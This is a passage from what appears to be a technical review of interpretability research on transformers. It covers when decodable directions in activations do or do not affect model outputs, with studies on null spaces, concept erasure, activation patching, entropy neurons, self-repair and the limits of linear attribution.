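| Residual stream, equal shift of all entries | 1 of 768 | none |
| Scores entering the final softmax, equal shift | 1 of 50,257 | 1 of 262,144 |
| Residual stream at earlier tokens, if only the next token counts | all 768, after the last layer | all 2,560, throughout the last 18 layers |

### Why the middle of the residual stream is different

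An MLP's hidden layer is the input to only one matrix, its down-projection, but the residual stream in a middle layer is the input to dozens. These are the query, key and value matrices of every later head, the up-projection of every later MLP, and the unembedding. The directions that all of these matrices map to zero form the null space of the matrix made by stacking them vertically.

After layer 8 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero, three layers remain. Each has 12 heads, and each head's query matrix has 64 rows, so the query matrices alone have 2,304 rows in total, acting on 768 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues checked these matrices and found no direction that all of them map to zero. The mean direction still has no effect, but only because LayerNorm removes it before any of the matrices is applied.

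Other directions may also have little effect on the output. An MLP's hidden layer may respond to a direction, only for the down-projection to remove the response, or the responses of two attention heads may cancel. Inertness in the middle of the residual stream is therefore a matter of degree, and the sensitivity matrix W_g indicates it better than a count of rows.

A single head, by contrast, does not respond to most of the residual stream's dimensions. In GPT-2 small, a head's query matrix responds to 64 dimensions and discards the other 704. A head receives at most 128 dimensions from other tokens, 64 through their keys and 64 through their values. A direction can therefore have no direct effect on the heads that carry out a particular task but still affect other heads.

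Makelov and colleagues measured a case of this with prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Three heads in layers 9 and 10 produce most of this answer by attending to the right name and copying it. Their stacked query matrices respond only to a 192-dimensional subspace of the model's 768 dimensions, so a random direction would have about half its length in that subspace. A direction trained to carry the order of the two names had 91% of its length in it.

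Makelov and colleagues then patched along this direction between prompts with the names in opposite orders, which reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 141% on average. A reduction of 100% would leave no preference, and anything higher means the model prefers the wrong name. Patching only along the part of the direction that the three heads can read gave a reduction of 128%, and patching only along the part they cannot read still gave 14%. The unreadable part lies in the null space of all three query matrices, but other heads read the same stream. Makelov and colleagues suspect that these other heads also explain why the trained direction did better than one computed from the three heads alone.

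In some newer architectures, layers don't all read from a single stream. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, replaces the running sum with a mechanism that lets each layer attend separately to the outputs of earlier layers (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). In GPT-2, if one block writes a vector and a later block writes its negative, the two cancel and nothing after that can recover either. In Kimi K3, a later layer can give the first output more weight than the second, so the vector may still have an effect. An analysis of such a model has to treat each layer's output as a separate activation.

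### Which output, and when?

A push that halves every difference between the next-token scores leaves their ranking unchanged, so it has no effect if only the most likely token counts as output. It does change the probabilities, so it can change the text when the model samples from them.

A direction that has no effect on the prediction of the next token may still affect later predictions. While a model generates text, each attention layer normally stores the key and value of every token in the key-value cache, which later tokens use. An activation can therefore influence the next token through the remaining layers and later tokens through the cache.

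A system with two state variables shows how this works. Let the state be (p, m), let the output be m, and let each time step move p into m and set p to zero:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad CA = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

C maps the current state to the current output, and CA maps it to the next output. Because p is in the null space of C, changing p doesn't affect the current output, but it changes the next output by the same amount that p changed. Kalman's definition of observability includes later outputs, so p is observable. If we treat tokens as time steps, a direction in a language model is unobservable only if it affects neither the next prediction nor any later one.

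A model's architecture determines how much of a token's activation can reach later tokens. In Kimi K3, which has a width of 7,168 (*Kimi K3* model card), 24 of the 93 layers store a vector of 512 numbers for each token (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026). At least 6,656 dimensions of a token's activation therefore can't reach later tokens through any one of these layers, although different layers can store different parts. The other 69 layers don't store individual tokens. Each head in them has a fixed-size memory, a 128 × 128 matrix (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). A forget gate lets old contents fade, so a direction that only these layers read could affect the next few sentences and then have no further effect.

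In neuroscience, neurons in the motor cortex show how activity can have no immediate effect but be useful later. They become active well before a movement starts, while the muscles stay still. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) recorded from monkeys that could see a target but had to wait for a signal to reach for it. During the wait, the changes in activity largely canceled out in the combinations of neurons that drive the muscles. They call such patterns output-null, and patterns that do drive the muscles output-potent. They found evidence of the same arrangement between the dorsal premotor cortex and the primary motor cortex, so output-null patterns can also keep a signal from passing from one brain area to the next.

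The canceled activity appears to set up the movement that follows. Churchland's *Motor Networks* describes simulations by Schimel, Kao and Hennequin of a network that moves an arm toward one of eight targets and may receive its instructions at any time. The simulations penalized slow, early and inaccurate movements, along with large or rapidly changing instructions. The total penalty was lowest when instructions arrived before the movement, because the network could hold them in output-null dimensions and its internal dynamics were strong enough to turn them into later output. The network prepared most when the output-null dimensions strongly influenced what it did next.

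This explanation of how the brain holds back movement is disputed. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on *Cortical activity in the null space*, argues that the model appears to contradict some earlier findings. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied a region that controls smooth eye movements and found that preparatory changes in firing predicted the movement, which counts against the null-space explanation there. They propose that the region's output adjusts how strongly the eyes respond to what they see, and so causes no movement by itself. The two-variable system already proves that a currently inert direction can matter later, so that principle doesn't depend on this dispute. The motor cortex adds a plausible example of a network that benefits from working this way.

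A transformer would produce a delayed effect differently from the cortex, where the activity itself moves from output-null to output-potent patterns. The transformer's stored keys and values stay the same, but later tokens have new queries that interact with them. To test for a delayed effect, a researcher can edit an activation at one token, run the model with and without the edit on the same continuation, and compare the predictions at every later position. If the continuations differed, one changed word could account for every difference after it.

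## How often do decoded features turn out not to affect behavior?

Existing studies do not support a single rate at which decoded features fail to affect behavior. Researchers have found some decodable properties whose removal changes nothing and others whose removal ruins a model's performance. They chose properties and layers for different reasons, and some specifically looked for properties that could be decoded but did not affect behavior. The same directions can also seem to affect behavior under one kind of edit but not another. The evidence is therefore easier to assess one experimental design at a time.

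### Properties that a task does not need

Early doubts were about the probes themselves. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced the random-label check for memorization, which they called control tasks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) recount in *Amnesic Probing* that probes often learned the meaningless labels well, because activations retain a lot of information about which word they came from.

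A network can also encode a real property that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still predicted tense from one encoder's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the same encoder was trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Across four encoders and three properties, the gap never exceeded three percentage points.

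Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When one encoder started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Even then, accuracy depended little on whether the training data varied in tense. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task with strings of letters and inserted a c into half of them at random. The encoders recorded whether a string contained a c, although this was irrelevant to the task, and smaller encoders did so less.

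These experiments show that an encoder can encode a feature that isn't useful for its task. But they didn't involve editing the activations, so they don't show whether tense affected the encoders' answers anyway.

### Erasing a property from BERT

Elazar and colleagues removed properties from BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They fitted a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it used, fitted a new classifier to what remained, and continued until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. If W holds one classifier's weights, each round changes the activation h to

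$$h' = h - W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} W h$$

which is the part of h in the null space of W. They call the whole test amnesic probing. For comparison, they removed equally many random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. Without any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the word itself was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
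|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Two of the six properties, the phrase boundaries, were easy to decode, but erasing them made no difference to word prediction. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate one. The damage rose with the number of directions removed, so the table doesn't show which properties matter most. Erasing grammatical relations removed nearly the whole activation, and removing random directions did almost as much harm.

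As a second control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether erasure had removed more than the property. They gave BERT the correct label back and retrained the output stage. Accuracy recovered fully for the coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the layer. Erasing information about them from some middle layers reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting a hidden word. BERT may therefore use this information in its middle layers and still encode it at the end, when it no longer affects the prediction.

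Results also depend on the erasure method. *LEACE* (2023) repeated the experiment for parts of speech, using a formula that removes everything a linear classifier could use. After 20 rounds, the iterative method had removed hundreds of dimensions, yet a classifier could still do better than guessing. The iterative method did the most damage at layer 6, while the LEACE formula did the most at layer 11.

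An edit can also come too late in the computation. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could decode how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. In the basic model, removing eight directions that encoded the distance between brackets lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. By contrast, blocking the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 points on the harder versions.

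Sharma and colleagues conclude that attention probably does use the probe directions for depth and distance, even though this result makes the model look as if it encodes them but ignores them. When they removed those directions from the attention head's queries and keys, the share of attention going to the right bracket fell by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report no random baseline for these edits, so some of that effect may be general damage. Their probes read the output of the final block. If they edited the residual stream there too, as their description suggests, those edits came after attention had found the bracket and could only test what the unembedding needs.

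### Both kinds of mismatch in a counting model

Huang and Chang studied a vision transformer in which some decodable activations had no effect and some poorly decodable ones had a strong effect. The model has 12 layers and divides a picture into patches. It computes an activation for each patch and one for an extra position, the CLS token, which the final classifier uses to produce its answer. Huang and Chang trained the model to count from 1 to 10 black shapes, each covering one or three whole patches, and it reached 100% accuracy on test images. They then copied activations between the images in 20 pairs (activation patching) and trained linear probes to read the total count from a single activation.

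| Layers | Probe on an object's patch | Patching an object's patch | Probe on CLS | Patching CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | low accuracy | changes the answer if it adds or removes an object | low accuracy | no change of answer |
| Middle | rising, but still weak | moves the answer toward the other image's count | rises above 90% | no change of answer |
| Final | above 90% | no change of answer | about 90% or more | changes the answer to the other image's count |

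The most surprising result was in the middle layers. Suppose object A is in both pictures, and object B is only in the first. Copying A's activation from the first run into the second changed the answer from one to two, although the second picture already contained A. A's activation must therefore contain information about the rest of the picture.

The copied activation does not encode an exact total. In another pair of pictures, one had a rectangle and three squares, and the other had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activation from the first picture into the second raised the answer from one to two at layers 6 to 8, counting from zero, and had no effect at layers 9 to 11. Copying one square's activation as well raised the answer to three at layers 6 and 7. Copying the activations of the rectangle and two squares never raised it to four.

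Huang and Chang offer an explanation for the pattern that they call preliminary, based on what attention still reads at each layer. In the middle layers, attention is still collecting information from the object patches, so changes to those patches affect the answer. The CLS token already contains a fairly accurate count at this stage, but later layers keep writing to it and can correct a patched value. In the final layers, the CLS token has settled and attention no longer passes on what the object patches contain.

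The classifier uses only the CLS token, so the architecture guarantees that object patches cannot affect the output only after the last layer. At layer 9, two more layers of attention could still use them. The model may have learned to ignore these patches by then, or the edit may have been too small. In the final layers, the count can be decoded from both object and background patches, so changing one patch leaves many copies of the old count. Replacing every activation except the CLS token would distinguish these explanations.

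The probes may have understated how much count information can be decoded from the middle layers. If they used the 1,000 counting images, they had about 750 training examples for 768 dimensions, and more data might have improved them. They also tested for the total count, whereas the patching results suggest that an object's activation holds less complete information.

### Sparse autoencoder features that track inputs

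Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured thousands of sparse autoencoder features in two ways. Both measures start with the logit lens, which passes a feature's direction directly through the final normalization and the unembedding, and take the 20 tokens with the highest logits.

The input score measures whether these 20 tokens also activate the feature. Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active and noted the most activating token in each. The score is the fraction of those most activating tokens that are among the 20 tokens.

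The output score measures whether amplifying the feature promotes the 20 tokens. On the prompt "In my experience," they raised the feature's strength by ten times the largest feature activation, then found the best-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

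The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without.

The study scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200 features respectively. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model's layers, most features had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and features in the layers between scored low on both.

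Selecting features by output score improved steering. The average number of favored tokens per generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 across all features to 1.1–1.4 across those scoring at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no such gain.

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier results for these features on AxBench, a public test of steering that also grades fluency and how well the output follows instructions. Part of that improvement came from rerunning the test. At layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, the published score was 0.191, their own unfiltered score was 0.293, and filtering raised it to 0.546. At layer 31, the figures were 0.140, 0.387 and 0.470, so filtering raised their own score by only about a fifth.

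An output score threshold of 0.01 excludes about 60% of the features, but not all of these are inert. The score covers only one prompt, one predicted token and the feature's own favored tokens. For example, one layer-8 feature responds to the word "primary" and has an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeatedly wrote "school", a word the score doesn't count, as if the previous word had been "primary".

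### Decoded directions that do have an effect

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a decoded direction that predicts whether a model's answer is correct passes a steering test. Moving activations from one end of the tested range to the other shifted the measured behavior by 9.1 percentage points on 617 questions not used to find the direction. A random direction shifted it by −0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The learned direction had an advantage of at least four points in all six models tested.

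Broader comparisons also suggest that decoded directions usually matter more than arbitrary ones. Wang and colleagues used probes to define subspaces for 12 linguistic concepts in the language model Pythia-1B, then calculated how sensitive the training loss was to changes within them. From step 64 of training onward, the loss was more sensitive to changes in these subspaces than in subspaces from control tasks in 90% of measurements across layers and checkpoints. This comparison is relative, so the sensitivity may still be small.

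Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, used 50 concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to measure how strongly the output responds to a small step along different directions. Compared with random directions, the typical response was 38% larger for probe directions and 90% larger for differences between average activations. They then restricted the probes to the directions that most affect the output. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and median steering scores rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Ordinary probes had therefore put much of their weight on directions that help detect a concept but have little effect on the output.

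A probe vector that fails to steer is poor evidence that a model ignores the concept, because the probe vector is a filter and may point in a different direction from the concept's pattern in the activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that probe vectors had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference between average activations. Researchers could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probe vector for the same amount of side effects, but this was not enough to make up for the difference in direction.

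High probe accuracy also does not identify the layer at which to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined a direction that separates spatial from symbolic problems in Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model. Intervening along this direction had the largest effect at layer 5, where the probe made no errors, but the probe also did well across layers 0 to 15. The single-direction intervention had no effect in a second model, BAGEL.

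### Structures that models learn from a prompt but fail to use

Some studies infer from a model's mistakes that it doesn't use a decoded feature. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe's predictions with a model's yes-or-no answers about which of two things causes the other. It concludes that models can encode which one is the cause without expressing it in their answers.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues studied structures that models could only have learned from the prompt. They assigned unrelated words to the points of a grid or a line and gave the model long sequences of neighboring words. As the sequence grew, distances between the words' activations came to reflect their distances on the grid. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a context if it has no causal effect on the model's response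 there.

In the first experiment, four open models had to name a word that could come next in a sequence. They did so reliably when the sequence was part of their own unfinished reply, but did poorly when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from their reply. The activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

The second experiment added examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on a 4-by-4 grid and was generally lower elsewhere. For one-step rules on that grid, a model could score 33% by repeating any transition from the sequence. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule cannot explain all the failures.

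The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini 2.5 models solved the grid tasks almost perfectly when given the coordinates. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

These experiments do not justify calling the grid representation inert, because Lepori and colleagues did not edit it to test its influence. They also found that the activations for the same words reflected the grid less well in the rule examples than in the original sequence. The model may therefore fail to carry the structure to where it is needed, rather than have it there and not use it. Success within an unfinished reply is also ambiguous, since a model could repeat a transition it has seen without using the grid.

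### What a null result requires

To show that a model does not use a property, an experimenter first has to remove or change all of it. Jiang did this by removing probe directions one after another and fitting a new probe each time. For two tasks, tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones and composing permutations, deleting a single direction had reduced small networks' performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. The properties had seemed not to affect behavior only because deleting one direction left part of them in place.

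One of Jiang's runs did give credible evidence that a decoded feature had no effect on behavior. Jiang erased 23 directions at one layer of a network trained on the odd-or-even task. A new probe then reached only 51.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but the network still solved the task. This result covers only linearly decodable information at that layer.

Complete erasure can do too much damage to be informative. On a bracket-counting task, Jiang had to remove 100 of 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random ones reduced the networks' performance by 31% to 64%. Removing 32 random dimensions reduced it by less than 4% for three of the five architectures, which made a fair comparison possible.

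The same standard applies to sparse autoencoders. Basu and colleagues edited 20 hazard features in Qwen and saw no change in its medical decisions, but they left 3,675 other features associated with hazards unedited.

A property erased in one place can also remain in copies at other token positions or in later layers. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered it to within 6 to 13 percentage points of the usual accuracy. Experimenters should therefore also fit new probes at later layers and other positions, and edit before the step that might use the property. Other parts of the network may also compensate for an edit, which can hide a real effect.

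Finally, the outcome measure must be sensitive to the erased feature. Erasing part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%, so a test on nouns alone would have missed most of the effect.

Steering experiments have a similar limit. When Shafran and Geva steered models gently enough to keep the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the 2.5% most likely. If the prompt makes all the words for a concept very unlikely, even an influential direction will hardly change their probabilities. A good check is to confirm that another edit of similar size at the same place changes the outcome.

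The number of cases tested also matters. If an edit changes none of 20 answers, it could still change up to 14% of answers overall, at the 95% confidence level.

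## When does linear analysis misjudge a direction's influence?

The sensitivity matrix W_g and most cheap rankings of directions start from a derivative. A derivative gives the effect of a very small push, but steering, patching and ordinary changes of input all move an activation by a finite amount. For an activation h, a push v and an output f, an exact formula connects the two:

$$f(h+v)-f(h)=\int_0^1 J(h+tv)\,v\;dt$$

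Pushing an activation by v changes the output by the average of J·v along the path of the push, where J is the Jacobian of the output. Linear analysis uses only the value of J·v at the starting point, so it estimates the effect well only if J·v changes little along the path.

Suppose y = ReLU(h − 3), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and ordinary inputs keep h between −1 and 1. The derivative is zero on every ordinary input, so W_g is zero too. But a push of 4 takes h from 0 to 4 and y from 0 to 1. Along that path, the derivative is zero for the first three quarters and one for the last quarter, so its average is ¼ and the effect is ¼ × 4 = 1. On ordinary inputs, a push of up to 2 in this direction has no effect, but a larger push can change y.

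The derivative can also vanish because the output has already saturated. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats an example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although lowering x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a smooth example, 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a derivative of only 0.034 at x = 1. At x = 0 the derivative is 5, about five times the actual rise. The usual remedy is integrated gradients, which averages derivatives taken at many points along the path between the two values of x.

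### How large the errors are in language models

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a single gradient calculation, which estimates each effect as the derivative times the change in activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak match between the two (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. In one badly estimated case, the effect rose steeply at first and then leveled off, like 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ.

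Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error for a change δ into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, and for smooth networks the remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of δ. Most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond, rather than from the nonlinear function of the neuron under study. The curvature of that function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the output, and using it to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%. Correcting for H, in five steps along the path, reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

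Adding a second-order term at the starting point, h = 0, would still miss the effect of ReLU(h − 3), because the second derivative there is also zero. Five equal steps from 0 to 4 start at 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. The derivative is nonzero only at 3.2, where it is 1, so summing the linear estimates for the steps gives 0.8, compared with a true effect of 1.

Linear analysis can also underestimate a direction's influence through attention, because the softmax barely responds to small changes in score when a weight is close to 0 or 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb: a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α). A weight of 0.001 rises to 0.5 when its score increases by 6.9, but the initial derivative predicts an increase in weight of only 0.007, about 70 times too small. *AtP* (2024) found many such underestimates for queries and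 keys. It corrects them by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

Whole networks also show thresholds. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations in six language models toward chosen directions and measured how far late activations moved. The response was small at first, a region called an activation plateau, and grew sharply only at larger angles. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found such regions by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. The path typically crossed a single boundary, although hundreds or thousands of units switched on or off along it. The boundaries became sharper with training and with model size. A derivative taken inside a plateau therefore understates the effect of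 a push across its boundary.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested whether any matrix M, like W_g, can describe the response to a push v. If one can, the response depends only on vᵀMv, in which the projections of v are squared. They fitted a formula with a free exponent p in place of 2. Random directions and principal components gave p of about 2, but differences between average activations, for concepts such as gender or wealth, gave about 2.3. The models were therefore slightly less sensitive to mixtures of two concept directions than a matrix would predict. If a model is equally sensitive to both directions, a push along an even mixture has to be about 5% larger to leave the plateau at p = 2.3 than at p = 2.

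### Entropy neurons

The best-studied example of influence that linear analysis misses is in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Stolfo and colleagues examined six MLP neurons in that layer that have unusually large output weights but barely change the differences between next-token scores. Training penalizes large weights, so they reasoned that these neurons must do something useful. Earlier work had named them entropy neurons because they change the prediction's entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

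To find out where these neurons write, Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding responds to them. These strengths, called singular values, drop to almost zero around index 755 of 768, so about a dozen directions form a near-null space. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into that space.

A last-layer neuron can still affect the prediction by changing the size of the residual stream, which changes the divisor in the final LayerNorm. Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, both with the divisor free to change (the total effect) and with it held at its original value (the direct effect). For 100 random neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a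 small fraction of it.

For example, suppose a model's final state is (2, 0, n). The model divides this state by its root mean square, then uses the first two numbers of the result as the scores of two possible tokens. The third number has no weight in either score.

| n | Root mean square | Score of top token | Its probability | Its probability with the divisor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 1.73 | 85% | 85% |
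| 4 | 2.58 | 0.77 | 68% | 85% |

Raising n from 0 to 4 makes the model less confident without changing its first choice. The direct effect is zero, but the total effect is 17 percentage points. The derivative at n = 0 is also zero, because the root mean square depends on n², which is flat there. At n = 4 the derivative is not zero, and extrapolating from it back to n = 0 predicts a rise of 13 points. Computing W_g on inputs that activate the neuron would therefore reveal most of its influence, if the calculation includes the normalization.

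GPT-2 small appears to use this mechanism to hedge its predictions. The neuron with the strongest effect slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they capped this neuron at its average activation from the first half, the entropy of the second-half predictions fell by up to 70%. They found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

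Dividing every score by the same positive number cannot change which token scores highest. Yet *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that fixing such neurons at their average activation can change a model's answer. The experiment gave models a false statement, then asked them to complete its opening words. Phi-1.5 normally completed "Kentucky's official language is" with "English" even after reading that the language was Japanese, but with the neurons fixed it answered "Japanese". Such changes were rare. Among prompts where Phi-1.5 had originally given neither the answer learned in training nor the prompt's answer, 2.5% switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were fixed. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of such prompts switched when the chosen neurons were fixed. Llama-3-8B's final normalization adds no constant after dividing, so rescaling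 alone cannot explain its switches. The neurons must also have changed the scores unequally, which is possible because directions in a near-null space still affect the scores slightly.

Sparse autoencoders also find features in directions to which the unembedding barely responds. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. Fewer than 1 in 200 had a substantial part of their encoder weights in the ten directions to which the unembedding responds least, and three quarters of those were active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Removing some of them changed the entropy of the predictions far more than removing random features. For a pair of features with especially large effects, the change shrank considerably when they froze the normalization.

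Removing other features in the same space had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these features may track a signal that helps attention heads attend to an uninformative token. If so, attention would no longer use the signal at this point, since no attention step follows the last layer. These features are good candidates for being decodable but inert. But entropy is only one summary of the output, so confirming that they are inert would require checking the probabilities themselves.

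### Compensation in later layers

Later layers can also offset an edit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer from a language model and found that another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation, called self-repair, for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

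Self-repair occurred in several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalization. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining score grows. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal,

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

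Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

Some compensation is linear. Suppose a head writes c into the stream and a later head writes −0.6c in response, so that the output is 0.4c. Removing the first head also removes the later head's −0.6c, so the output falls by 0.4c instead of c. The full derivative of the output with respect to c is 0.4, which correctly predicts this change. Linear analysis misjudges the first head's influence here only if it counts the direct path and ignores the later head.

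Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair is of this kind. In four language models judging whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement, and measured the contribution of 81 later directions at each step. For 68 of them, the contribution depended reliably on how far the first neurons had moved. Straight lines fitted at three steps predicted the two steps in between, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Fifty-two of the 68 directions opposed the first neurons' signal even in the unedited model. The response leveled off once the neurons were moved past their value on the opposite statement.

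These results support linear analysis within the range that ordinary inputs cover, although many smooth curves look nearly straight over such a short range. The proportion of 68 in 81 can't be generalized to other directions, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that write words related to truth. They also found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so both figures may be right.

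A true backup would be harder to find. Let s and b be two components, each with value 1, and let the output be

$$y = s + b - sb$$

Removing either component leaves y at 1, and both derivatives are zero, but removing both components takes y to 0. Every test on a single component gives the same result for b as for a component that does nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a component's activation, its derivative and the effect of removing it alone cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

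The main example is the set of three heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small's "Mary and John" task. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 from 2.57, because other heads take over. Removing eight documented backup heads as well lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of the individual removals' effects. This excess does not prove that the backups are nonlinear, because a linear system can produce one too. In the linear example with 0.6c, removing the first head lowers the output by 0.4c and removing the second raises it by 0.6c. These effects add up to a rise of 0.2c, but removing both heads lowers the output by 0.4c.

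Some of the compensation in this task comes not from the backup heads but from heads that resemble the opposing neurons Ahmad and colleagues found. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the task's self-repair to two heads that push against the name the model is about to predict. When the copying heads are removed, these two have less to suppress.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues remove the main heads first and then measure how much the effect of removing each other head grows. This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. But it requires knowing which components to remove first. When they started by removing a different set of three heads, chosen so that the removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

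### The effect depends on what else changes

Activation patching measures finite changes exactly, but its result depends on the run that receives the patch. Suppose a model processes a clean prompt and an altered one. A researcher can copy a head's output from the altered run into the clean run and measure how far the correct answer's score falls, or copy its output from the clean run into the altered run and measure how far the score rises. In a linear network, the fall and the rise are equal. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) define the interaction as the fall minus the rise, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the model.

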